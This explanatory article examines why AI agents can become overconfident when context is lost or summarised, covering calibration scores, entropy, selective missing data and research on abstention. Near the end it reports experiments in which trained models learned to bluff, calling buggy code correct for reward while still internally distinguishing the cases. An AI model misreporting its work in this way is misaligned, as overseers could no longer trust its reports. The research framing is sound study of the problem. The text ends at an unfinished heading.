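# Why losing context can make an AI agent more confident, and how to detect it

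## What counts as context, confidence and loss

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or searching the web. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as input for the next call. The model itself keeps nothing between calls. On each call, it has only what it learned in training and what the software provides. Its context is everything it can read on that call.

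An answer often looks the same when part of the context is missing. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images that nobody had attached. On average, the models described these images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Whether this is overconfidence depends on how we define confidence and on how the same models behave when the image is attached.

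### What the context contains

The software around the model is its scaffold, though usage varies. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory handling, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. It also notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), from the United Nations University, uses "harness" broadly too. The broad sense of either word is more useful for discussing lost context, because a fault anywhere in that software can change what reaches the model.

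Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the contents piece by piece for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Item in the context | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server |
| Tool definitions | Codex, OpenAI's interface, and outside servers the user has connected |
| Base instructions | A file that ships with Codex, unless the user's settings name another |
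| Rules on file access, network access and asking permission | Templates inside Codex |
| Standing instructions from the user or developer | A settings file, and text that Codex gathers from several places |
| Working directory and command shell | Codex |
| The request | The user |
| Earlier messages, tool calls and tool results | The loop, which appends them as it runs |

The last row soon outgrows the others. Codex sends the whole list again at every step, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, has to hold both this list and the output.

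Other agents add long-term memory, which the scaffold stores outside the context and copies in when it seems relevant. Some use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the scaffold searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the context. Much of this is hidden from the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads project instructions, saved notes, tool names and descriptions of available skills before the user types anything, and some of what the model receives never appears on screen.

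### Four kinds of loss

Scaffold loss occurs when part of what the scaffold should supply fails, is removed, or is replaced by something wrong or incomplete. The simplest kind is a missing input, such as when an upload fails, a search tool returns nothing, or an instruction file is in a folder the scaffold does not check.

An input can also be incomplete or irrelevant. A search may return a report on the right company for the wrong year, or a long file may be cut off halfway. The amount of missing text is a poor guide to the amount of missing information. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) kept only the opening portion of passages to see how a model's uncertainty responded, and noted that this does not remove relevant content evenly. If the answer is in the first line, for example, the first half of the passage still contains it.

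False input is a different problem from lost context. For example, a tool might return yesterday's price as today's, or a document might give the wrong dose. The context may then contain everything the model needs to give a definite answer, but that answer will be wrong.

Finally, the scaffold may replace the original with a summary. This is usually called compaction, and agents do it routinely when the context window fills up. Codex swaps its list of items for a shorter one once the token count passes a threshold. Claude Code summarises the conversation, then rereads up to five of the files it had used. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, only its path is restored. Rules tied to particular folders are summarised with everything else. The model can still see from a path that the file exists, but it has no such pointer to a rule that the summary leaves out.

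These kinds overlap, since a summary can be incomplete or false, but they need different checks. A few lines of code can detect an empty field, but detecting a bad summary requires the original history or another record of what happened.

### Three meanings of confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three signals that people call confidence.

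One measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the context and the tokens before it. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. In a multiple-choice test, they can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". If they can't see the probabilities, they may ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. Semantic entropy, a related measure, captures how much the meaning of the answers varies.

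Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, for instance "80%". Confidence also shows in behaviour, through whether the model answers or acts when it could have asked a question or abstained. Abstaining means declining to answer or reporting that information is missing.

The probability a model gives an answer, the confidence it states and the confidence its actions convey can disagree. Suppose an agent is cancelling a subscription, and the contract page with the notice period fails to load. The model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.55 and "60 days" a probability of 0.30. When asked how sure it is, it writes "90%". It then sends a cancellation letter based on 30 days without checking with anyone. The letter shows no doubt, so someone who sees only the letter can't tell that the probability was 0.55.

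Behaviour does depend partly on the other two signals, the probability of the chosen answer and the stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and recorded both signals, collecting stated confidence in a separate pass. They then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Each signal helped to predict which questions a model would decline, even after allowing for the other, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The decisions fitted a threshold of confidence below which a model abstains, so two models with equal confidence can behave differently if their thresholds differ. A fifth model abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few to analyse, although the prompt recommended caution.

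### Scoring confidence

A confidence measure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 should be correct. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

Three scores are in common use, and a small invented example shows what each one measures. An agent answers five questions about a contract.

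| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | wrong | 0.8100 |
| C | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 |
| D | 0.75 | wrong | 0.5625 |
| E | 0.60 | wrong | 0.3600 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The last column adds up to 1.775, so the score is 1.775 / 5 = 0.355. A lower score is better, and these confidences did worse than giving 0.5 for every answer, which would have scored 0.25.

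Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Dividing the five answers at a confidence of 0.8 gives two groups. A, B and C have an average confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.667, a gap of 0.217. D and E average 0.675 and are both wrong, a gap of 0.675. The ECE is 3/5 × 0.217 + 2/5 × 0.675 = 0.40.

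AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the probability of winning that bet. A coin flip would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The example has two right answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs, and the bet loses only when C is paired with B. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

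These confidences rank the answers rather well but are far too high, averaging 0.80 when only 40% of the answers are right. Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, which would stay the same if 0.40 were subtracted from each. Conversely, a confidence of 0.40 for every answer would match the overall accuracy exactly but would not help identify which answers to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant of this kind to show that calibration alone does not make a measure informative.

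| | Average confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.80 | 0.355 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Each one lower by 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.195 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 for every answer | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ECE in the middle row depends on how the answers are grouped. It is 0.22 with the same two groups and zero with all five answers in one group. Real studies use far more answers, but the choice of groups still affects the result.

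Coding agents show the same split between the level of confidence estimates and their order. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a finished code change would solve its task. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs first lowered the estimates and improved ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. But the estimates fell almost as much for good changes (0.11) as for bad ones (0.12), and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. A purely numerical correction of the original estimates brought ECE down to 0.01. Such a correction reflects the success rate in the data used to fit it, so if those data come from runs with the context intact, there is no reason to expect it to hold once part of the context is lost.

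For an overseer, the person or system responsible for checking the agent, AUROC is often the more important number because it bears on which answers to check. A middling AUROC is of limited use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. Missing context can lower AUROC further. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions that depended on a definition it did not have, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.617. Where the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC was 0.463, slightly worse than chance.

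Scores also depend on which kind of confidence researchers measure, so a result about one kind may not hold for another. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two errors were about equal.

Confidence is also harder to assess for agents, because their tasks have many steps. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying these gives 0.25 for the whole task. But the true probability of success is 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Lost context could plausibly create such dependence between steps, since every later step may rely on the same missing file.

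### Three findings and the comparisons they need

Reports that a model is "overconfident without context" can mean three different things.

The strongest claim is that confidence rises when context is lost. To show this, researchers have to ask the same questions with the full context and with part of it removed, and measure confidence the same way both times. High confidence without the context is not enough, since it may have been even higher with it. Studies that changed the context have found confidence moving in both directions. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model's stated confidence in the same partial solutions was higher, on average, with additional context than in the baseline setting. This shows that added context can raise confidence in identical work, but not that removing context does. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's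 stated confidence fell by about 4.8 points when information was missing, as it should.

A weaker finding is that confidence stays level while accuracy falls. Showing this takes the same pair of runs, but the researchers must also mark the answers. Van Buuren asked gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024, what "AFC" stands for. With a passage about the Super Bowl, it answered "American Football Conference" every time. Without the passage, it consistently answered "Asian Football Confederation". Confidence, measured by repeated sampling, was 1.0 in both conditions. The model was consistently right with the text and consistently wrong without it on 41 of 400 questions. Across the 148 questions that depended most clearly on the text, average accuracy dropped to 0.05 without it and average confidence to 0.52, so confidence fell, but much less than it should have.

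The remaining finding is that the model answers where it should abstain. Testing for this requires a condition in which no answer has support, but it doesn't require measuring confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so that any other choice was an error. The questions kept all their clinical details, so this tests whether the model notices that no option fits more than whether it notices a gap in the evidence. A test like this also needs answerable questions, or a model that always abstained would get full marks.

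Testing the effect of false context also requires a run with no document, because replacing a true document with a false one both removes true information and adds false information. If the model answers correctly from its training with no document but wrongly with the false one, the false document caused the error. If it is wrong in both runs, the loss of the true document may be enough to explain the error. Abstention rates measured in one of these conditions cannot be assumed to hold in another. A false document that gives a definite answer leaves no visible gap for the model to report, so the model would need some reason to distrust the source in order to abstain.

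## How removing information can raise confidence

A careful reasoner can regain confidence by losing information that was a reason for doubt, even though losing information usually makes such a reasoner less sure. This can happen without any mistake in the reasoning. Trained models can also make the mistake of staying confident when too little information remains to support an answer.

### Uncertainty falls only on average

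Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers to a question Y have probabilities p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Suppose we can also observe X, which may have some bearing on Y. Each value x gives the answers new probabilities, and so a new entropy, H(Y|X = x). The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average of these, with more weight on the more likely values of x:

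H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x) ≤ H(Y).

The inequality always holds, so observing X cannot increase uncertainty on average. But observing a particular value x can leave us much less certain than before, as long as the other values reduce uncertainty enough to offset the increase.

In the blog post *George and the NIE* (2007), a character called George believes that Iran probably has an active nuclear weapons programme, and then a new intelligence report comes out. George reasons that the report can't have made the programme less likely, because a probability closer to one half would mean more entropy, and conditioning reduces entropy. He concludes that the report must have made the programme more likely. His mistake is that conditioning reduces entropy only on average over the possible reports, so a particular report can still increase it.

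The same point applies to an agent that loses part of its context. Suppose an agent must decide whether it is safe to run a migration, which is a change to the structure of a database. The migration has passed its tests, and 95% of migrations that pass are safe. The agent then reads in a log that the tests ran on an outdated copy of the database. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 migrations that passed.

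| What the log shows | Safe | Unsafe | Share safe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale database | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| Current database | 890 | 10 | 98.9% | 0.09 bits |
| Either | 950 | 50 | 95% | 0.29 bits |

Before the agent reads the log, the odds that the migration is safe are 950 to 50, or 19:1. Stale databases account for 40 of the 50 unsafe migrations (80%) but only 60 of the 950 safe ones (6.3%), so this log is about 12.7 times as likely if the migration is unsafe. Dividing 19 by 12.7 gives odds of 1.5:1, or a 60% probability that the migration is safe. Entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. Averaged over both kinds of log, it still falls to 0.18 bits (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.09), as the inequality requires.

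Later the context window fills up, and the scaffold replaces the history with a summary that includes the passing tests but omits the log. (A later section covers how often real summaries drop such caveats.) The agent's confidence goes back to 95%. It reasoned correctly each time from the information it had, but it may now run a migration that it would have held back an hour earlier.

### Random and selective loss

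Whether 95% is too high depends on which logs the summaries leave out. If they omit half the logs regardless of content, about 475 of the 500 migrations without a log will be safe. An agent that is 95% confident in the safety of each one is therefore calibrated. It is too confident about the 50 with stale databases and slightly underconfident about the rest, and these errors cancel out. It would make better decisions with the logs, but 95% is the right confidence without them.

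If summaries are more likely to lose bad news, the errors no longer cancel.

| Logs that the summaries lose | Migrations left without a log | Safe among these | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| All of both kinds | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| 90% of the stale, 10% of the current | 180 | 143 | 79% |
| All of the stale, none of the current | 100 | 60 | 60% |

An agent that still answers 95% is overconfident by 16 points in the third row and 35 in the last, even if every sentence in the summary is true. To correct this, the agent has to treat the missing log as evidence, which requires knowing that there should be a log and roughly how material is selected for the summaries.

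Statisticians have studied the same problem in surveys and trials. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing. A textbook chapter, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains the three categories that grew out of this work. Data are "missing completely at random" if every case has the same chance of being missing, as when summaries drop half of all logs at random. They are "missing at random" if the chance depends only on things we can still see. For example, summaries might lose more logs from long sessions, and an agent that knows each session's length could allow for that. Data are "missing not at random" if the chance depends on the missing content, and an agent then can't correct the error from what remains without some assumption about the loss.

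In an example adapted from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a fair die and tells you either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random when both are true. If you hear the first message, the probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to this message, while a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time. Giving each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4 ignores this difference. The paper attributes this error to "conditioning within the wrong sample space", meaning one that leaves out how the speaker chose the message.

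*Updating Probabilities* calls the smaller space "naive" and the larger one "sophisticated". The sophisticated space includes the speaker's protocol, meaning what the speaker would have said in every possible situation. Outside simple puzzles, the protocol can be very hard to write down, and the need for it may only become clear afterwards. An agent reading a summary has the same difficulty if nobody has told it what the summariser tends to omit.

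Selective reporting can make a listener overconfident even when every statement is true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines someone hired to sell a closed box that may contain a diamond. The seller can make only true statements but doesn't have to reveal everything. If the seller mentions a blue stamp that is evidence of a diamond, the buyer should give it less weight than if they had examined the whole box themselves, because the seller would have left out any bad signs.

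Selective loss can raise confidence above its original level. Suppose the test system logs a warning only when the database is stale. The absence of a warning is then evidence that the database is not stale, and an agent with the full history can raise its confidence from 95% to 98.9%. If a summary has dropped the warning, an agent that assumes the history is complete will also reach 98.9%, even though the migration's full record supports only 60%. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether language models can make this kind of inference, in which a missing record counts against a claim only if the records are complete enough. In one version of the test, models must also describe the scope of the question and of the evidence.

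In the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, warning a model that information might be missing had little effect on its confidence. They added warnings of increasing strength to the same 500 questions. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and asked for a cautious answer. Compared with no warning, stated confidence fell by 1 to 4 percentage points in the five models. The questions themselves were unchanged and accuracy stayed about the same, so a large fall would have been a mistake, although the paper treats the small one as a failure. The test doesn't show how the models would respond to a true warning.

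### Classifiers that stay confident on very little

The reasoner so far has followed the rules of probability, but trained models may not. Some of the clearest early evidence comes from small neural networks that picked an answer from a fixed set of options.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, developed a method called input reduction. It starts by measuring how much each word in an input matters. If f(y|x) is the probability the model gives its original answer y on input x, the importance of a word is

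f(y|x) − f(y|x without that word).

The method deletes the least important word, measures the importance of the remaining words again, and repeats this while the model's answer stays the same. To save time, the researchers estimated importance from the model's gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word. They also tried deleting several different low-importance words at each step to find the shortest input that still produced the same answer.

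One test used SQuAD, a set of reading questions where the model has to pick the answer out of a paragraph. The test shortened only the question and left the paragraph intact. In one paragraph, Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his "Colorado Springs experiments". The full question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

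Confidence rose in that example, but it fell slightly on SQuAD as a whole and on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. It rose on VQA, a set of questions about images. In general, confidence stayed close to its original level, even though the average SQuAD question had shrunk to 2.3 words. People did much worse with the shortened questions, dropping from 81 to 32 out of 100 on SQuAD.

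In another example, the paragraph said where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method removed "Broncos" first, so nobody could tell which team the question was about. The model's confidence in the start and end of its answer went from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88, and stayed at about that level until only "did practice Super?" was left.

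The answers stayed correct in these examples because input reduction allows only deletions that leave the answer unchanged. The method therefore shows that a model can stay confident after the question no longer determines one answer, but it can't show accuracy falling while confidence stays level. It also searches for deletions that barely lower confidence, whereas a failed upload or a full context window removes text regardless of the effect on confidence. The results prove that incomplete inputs can leave a model confident, but not how often ordinary losses produce such inputs.

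Feng and colleagues traced the problem to training, which had never taught the models to lower their confidence on inputs with no good answer. To test a remedy, they trained the models further to spread probability over many answers when the input had been reduced. SQuAD questions could then be cut to an average of 5.0 words without changing the model's answer, compared with 2.3 before, and accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. The Tesla question could now be cut only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened questions did not have the same benefit.

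Image classifiers have the same weakness. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blanked out 95% of each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the pixels that most supported the classifier's prediction. One classifier, ResNet20, was 92.5% accurate on both the full images and the remaining 5% of pixels. Average confidence rose in all three types of classifier, by between 0.012 and 0.035. Four people shown 100 of these reduced images identified only 19% correctly, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full images.

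The result depended heavily on which pixels remained. With a random 5% instead, ResNet20's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Even carefully chosen pixels worked poorly for other classifiers. A ResNet18 network classified images with 94.8% accuracy from the pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet18, trained separately on the same full images, reached only 25.8% on those pixels.

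However, when the researchers trained new classifiers on only the chosen pixels, accuracy on similarly reduced test images was again about 92.5% for ResNet20. They concluded that the pixels contained real patterns in the dataset that people couldn't see. But the original classifier had picked the pixels to support its own prediction, so their positions may have given away the class.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They compare it to a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. The rulers helped predict cancer in that collection, but they would be useless in a clinic that measures every mole. An agent could make a similar mistake by guessing a missing file's contents from its name. Its guesses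 might usually be right, and its confidence might be justified on average, but the guesses would fail on unusual files.

Training on incomplete images helped somewhat. When the researchers randomly blanked out 20% of the pixels during training and testing, the classifiers needed more of an image to reach the same confidence. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on normal images but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

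### Tests on language models

Unlike those classifiers, language models can reply that something is missing. They also have far more background knowledge, so being confident with little context is sometimes reasonable. Studies that vary the evidence given to language models mostly find that confidence moves in the expected direction, though not always far enough.

In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), giving a model part of the relevant evidence raised its confidence slightly, and giving it all of it raised confidence more. Losing useful evidence should therefore lower confidence in that setting. Irrelevant evidence should have made no difference, but it lowered confidence on most of the measures. Removing irrelevant evidence could thus make a model more confident without making it overconfident. In *Reasoning Shift*, however, extra material raised confidence.

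Van Buuren also found that removing the passage usually raises uncertainty. Of 400 questions, 175 had consistently correct answers with the full passage and varied answers without it. For example, when asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50, the model always answered "Golden anniversary" with the passage, but without it gave several answers, the most common only 40% of the time. The model answered another 54 questions correctly and consistently both with and without the passage, presumably because it had learned the answers in training. Both groups are larger than the group of 41 questions on which the model became consistently wrong. But the experiment did not compare random loss with the selective loss of caveats, so it doesn't show how the model would have handled the migration.

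There is some evidence that stated confidence can rise. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each medical question with "the information is insufficient", and the five models differed in how they responded.

| Model | Stated confidence, original options | Stated confidence, correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 |
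| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Confidence fell in the three OpenAI models and rose in the two open models. It rose more in LLaMA, but the probability LLaMA assigned to its chosen option averaged only 0.28 after the change, so the rise was in the confidence it stated in writing. This rise is also weak evidence about lost context, because all the clinical details were still present and the instructions differed between the two runs. Both open models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they ran in compressed form.

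Other researchers have removed the question itself. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models saw only the answer options from multiple-choice tests and did better than a baseline that always chose the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined how 12 newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, chose answers without the question. Some of their methods were sensible, such as recalling facts and ruling out options that were false in themselves, so this success may not always come from exploiting flaws in the tests. Other methods were shallow. One model picked the right answer because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. This method failed when the researchers substituted a correct answer that did belong in a kitchen, such as a gas stove. These tests measured accuracy, not confidence,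 but they show why a model's answer isn't always a blind guess when part of the input is missing.

The closest successors to input reduction cut words from the prompts of language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples, and could delete an average of 65.3% of the characters without changing the content of the output. For two models with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), the average cuts were 85.8% and 79.1%. The average was 51.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and only 44.1% for a 24-billion-parameter one, so size was not the only factor. As with input reduction, the search kept only deletions that preserved the output. Much of the deleted text was probably redundant, in which case there was no reason for the models' confidence to fall.

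*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) uses a design better suited to studying accidental loss. It removes words from a question at four levels of severity, each removing everything the previous level did and more. The removal rules are fixed in advance and don't depend on the model's confidence. Measuring confidence at every level would show whether it falls as the question becomes unanswerable, without the bias of searching for inputs on which confidence stays high.

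### People who hear one side

Experiments with people have tested selective loss more directly. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short descriptions of six legal cases. Some read the arguments of one side and others read both. All predicted how many of 20 "jurors", who had read both sides, would favour the plaintiff. They also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

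The students who read one side knew they were missing the other, and the researchers reminded them for every case. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had to guess at the missing arguments as well as the jurors' reactions. Instead, their ranges averaged 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for students who read both sides. In a second version with filmed arguments, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. Students given one side also leaned towards it in their predictions. In the first version, students who read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than those who read both, but those who read only the defendant's side did not.

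Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how well the available evidence fits together. One side's arguments usually agree with each other, and the other side's arguments conflict with them. This would also explain an earlier experiment in which people became more confident as they received more information, because the new information mostly agreed with what they already had. If so, removing information should raise confidence when it conflicts with the rest of the evidence and lower confidence when it agrees.

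The bias shrank when the researchers asked some students to rate how strong the missing side's arguments were likely to be before making a prediction. Predictions from students who had read opposite sides differed by an average of 2.7 votes with this step, compared with 7.1 without it.

People who don't know that anything is missing are closer to an agent whose summary omits a log without any indication. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against, and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for one side, with no sign that there were others. They rated the adequacy of their information almost identically to the control group. About 88% of those who had read only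 the case for merging recommended merging, compared with 55% of the control group and 23% of those who had read only the case against.

People with half the information were also more confident in their recommendation than the control group (0.71 versus 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). When some of them read the other side, their confidence fell to 0.67 and their recommendations became close to the control group's. The confidence result was exploratory, not a main hypothesis specified in advance. Their higher confidence is also less clearly a mistake than the narrow ranges in the legal experiment, because these participants had no particular reason to suspect that information was missing.

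Neither experiment tested language models, whose confidence may depend on things other than how well arguments fit together. The human results are a reason to run the same comparison on agents, giving them one side or both. They also suggest that when an agent knows a log or document is missing, it may help to ask the agent what the missing item might have shown before it acts.

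## Why language models answer instead of reporting a gap

Language models sometimes write "I don't know" or "the file didn't load", but they often answer even when information is missing. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Tests and training may reward guesses. Models may imitate authors who had information the models lack. They may not detect that anything is missing, or a familiar name may suppress an internal tendency to refuse. Some of these explanations are supported by a proof and others by experiments, but the evidence on lost context in particular is mostly indirect.

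### Scoring that rewards guesses

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

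Abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

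| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In the earlier subscription example, the contract page failed to load and the agent gave "30 days" a probability of 0.55. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the agent's best choice is to answer "30 days", but with the penalty it is to report that the page is missing. Lost context usually lowers p, but without a penalty, guessing is still the best choice however far p falls. Kalai and colleagues note that RAG doesn't solve this problem, because the scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

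The proof covers a test-taker that maximises its expected score. Whether it explains real models depends on how developers train them, and the evidence on that is less direct. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an honest "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer with invented details. Developers want high scores on such tests, so they plausibly select for guessing, but a list of benchmarks can't show how much of the behaviour comes from this. A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

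Training experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but "entirely suppress abstention". With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model instead learned to abstain, because many groups of sampled answers early in training contained only errors and abstentions. Once every answer in a group was an abstention, all had the same score and the model stopped learning.

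*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward both for right answers and for admitting uncertainty. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 40.2%, compared with 22.3% before. Abstaining every time would also have earned full reward, but a separate penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour encouraged it to keep answering when it was confident.

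In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the threshold by training a small model on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining should earn the same average reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty of about 9, the model had almost stopped answering by the end of both runs. But it kept answering in the one run with a penalty of about 3, even though this was slightly above the threshold. The researchers attribute such cases to the model's success rate improving during training.

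The formula predicted roughly where the model's behaviour would change, using a single number measured in advance. But the model did not behave like the ideal test-taker. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to t = 0.9, it gave up on nearly all the problems, even though it was presumably at least 90% likely to solve some of them.

Their experiment with code models is closer to an agent's work. Two models reviewed short programs, and the verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward b, whether or not it was true. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward r, but only with an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability p, looking for one in a buggy program earns pr on average, so calling the program correct earns more when pr is less than b. When pr was 95% of b, both models ended up calling almost every buggy program correct. When pr was three times b, they found most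 of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewarding an agent heavily for reporting gaps could similarly lead to false alarms.

These models may still have held the information that they stopped reporting. On a set of logic puzzles with the same reward structure, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before training. After training had taught the model to bluff, the classifier still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. (A later section covers such probes for unanswerable questions.)

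A better scoring rule helps only if the model's estimate of its chance of being right drops when context is lost. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions that, for thresholds in general, a model's uncertainty may not match its true chance of being right. When van Buuren removed the Super Bowl passage, gpt-4o-mini gave the same wrong expansion of "AFC" every time. A model that confident would answer at almost any threshold. Scoring can therefore explain why a model answers when its confidence is low, but not why its confidence stays high after context is lost. Developers can also train models on deliberately broken tasks where reporting the gap is the right answer, as a later section describes.

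### Copying authors who knew more

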